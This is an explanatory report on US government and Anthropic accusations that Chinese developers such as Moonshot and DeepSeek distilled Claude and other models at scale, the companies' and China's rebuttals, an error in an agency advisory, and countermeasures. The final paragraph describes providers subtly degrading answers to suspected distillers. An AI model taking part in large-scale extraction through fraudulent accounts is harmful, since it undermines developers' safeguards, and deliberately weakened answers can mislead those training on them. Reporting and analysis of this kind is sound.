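In *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, Chow (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. Officials claimed that Moonshot had used Fable's answers in its new model, Kimi K3.

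Moonshot had rejected similar rumours a day earlier. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* ("Kimi K3 takes off, and Moonshot responds to the controversy"), quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's corporate business, as saying that K3's improvement came mainly from original changes to its architecture and that it was not a distilled copy of existing models. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized the release of K3's weights, acknowledged that distillation couldn't account for its performance.

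Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation and praised some of K3's technical innovations. But Moonshot could have designed K3's architecture itself and still used Claude's answers for part of its SFT, so Huang's explanation doesn't settle whether it did.

The government made its broadest accusation in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and listed SFT among the uses. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained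 this way.

The document contains at least one error. The agencies include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025. This doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but it makes the details harder to trust.

China's commerce ministry called US claims about AI distillation groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused the US of a double standard. It had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

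DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times in June either, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026).

American developers also learn from Chinese models. NVIDIA, for example, openly lists models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.AI among the teacher models for Nemotron. Training on an openly licensed model's answers is different from using fraudulent accounts, so this example doesn't establish a double standard. But if the accusations against Chinese developers are true, some of what their models learned from Claude or GPT may have reached NVIDIA's model indirectly.

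Countermeasures against distillation could lower the quality of model-written data. The US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, and Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. A developer wrongly suspected of it might unknowingly train on deliberately weakened answers.
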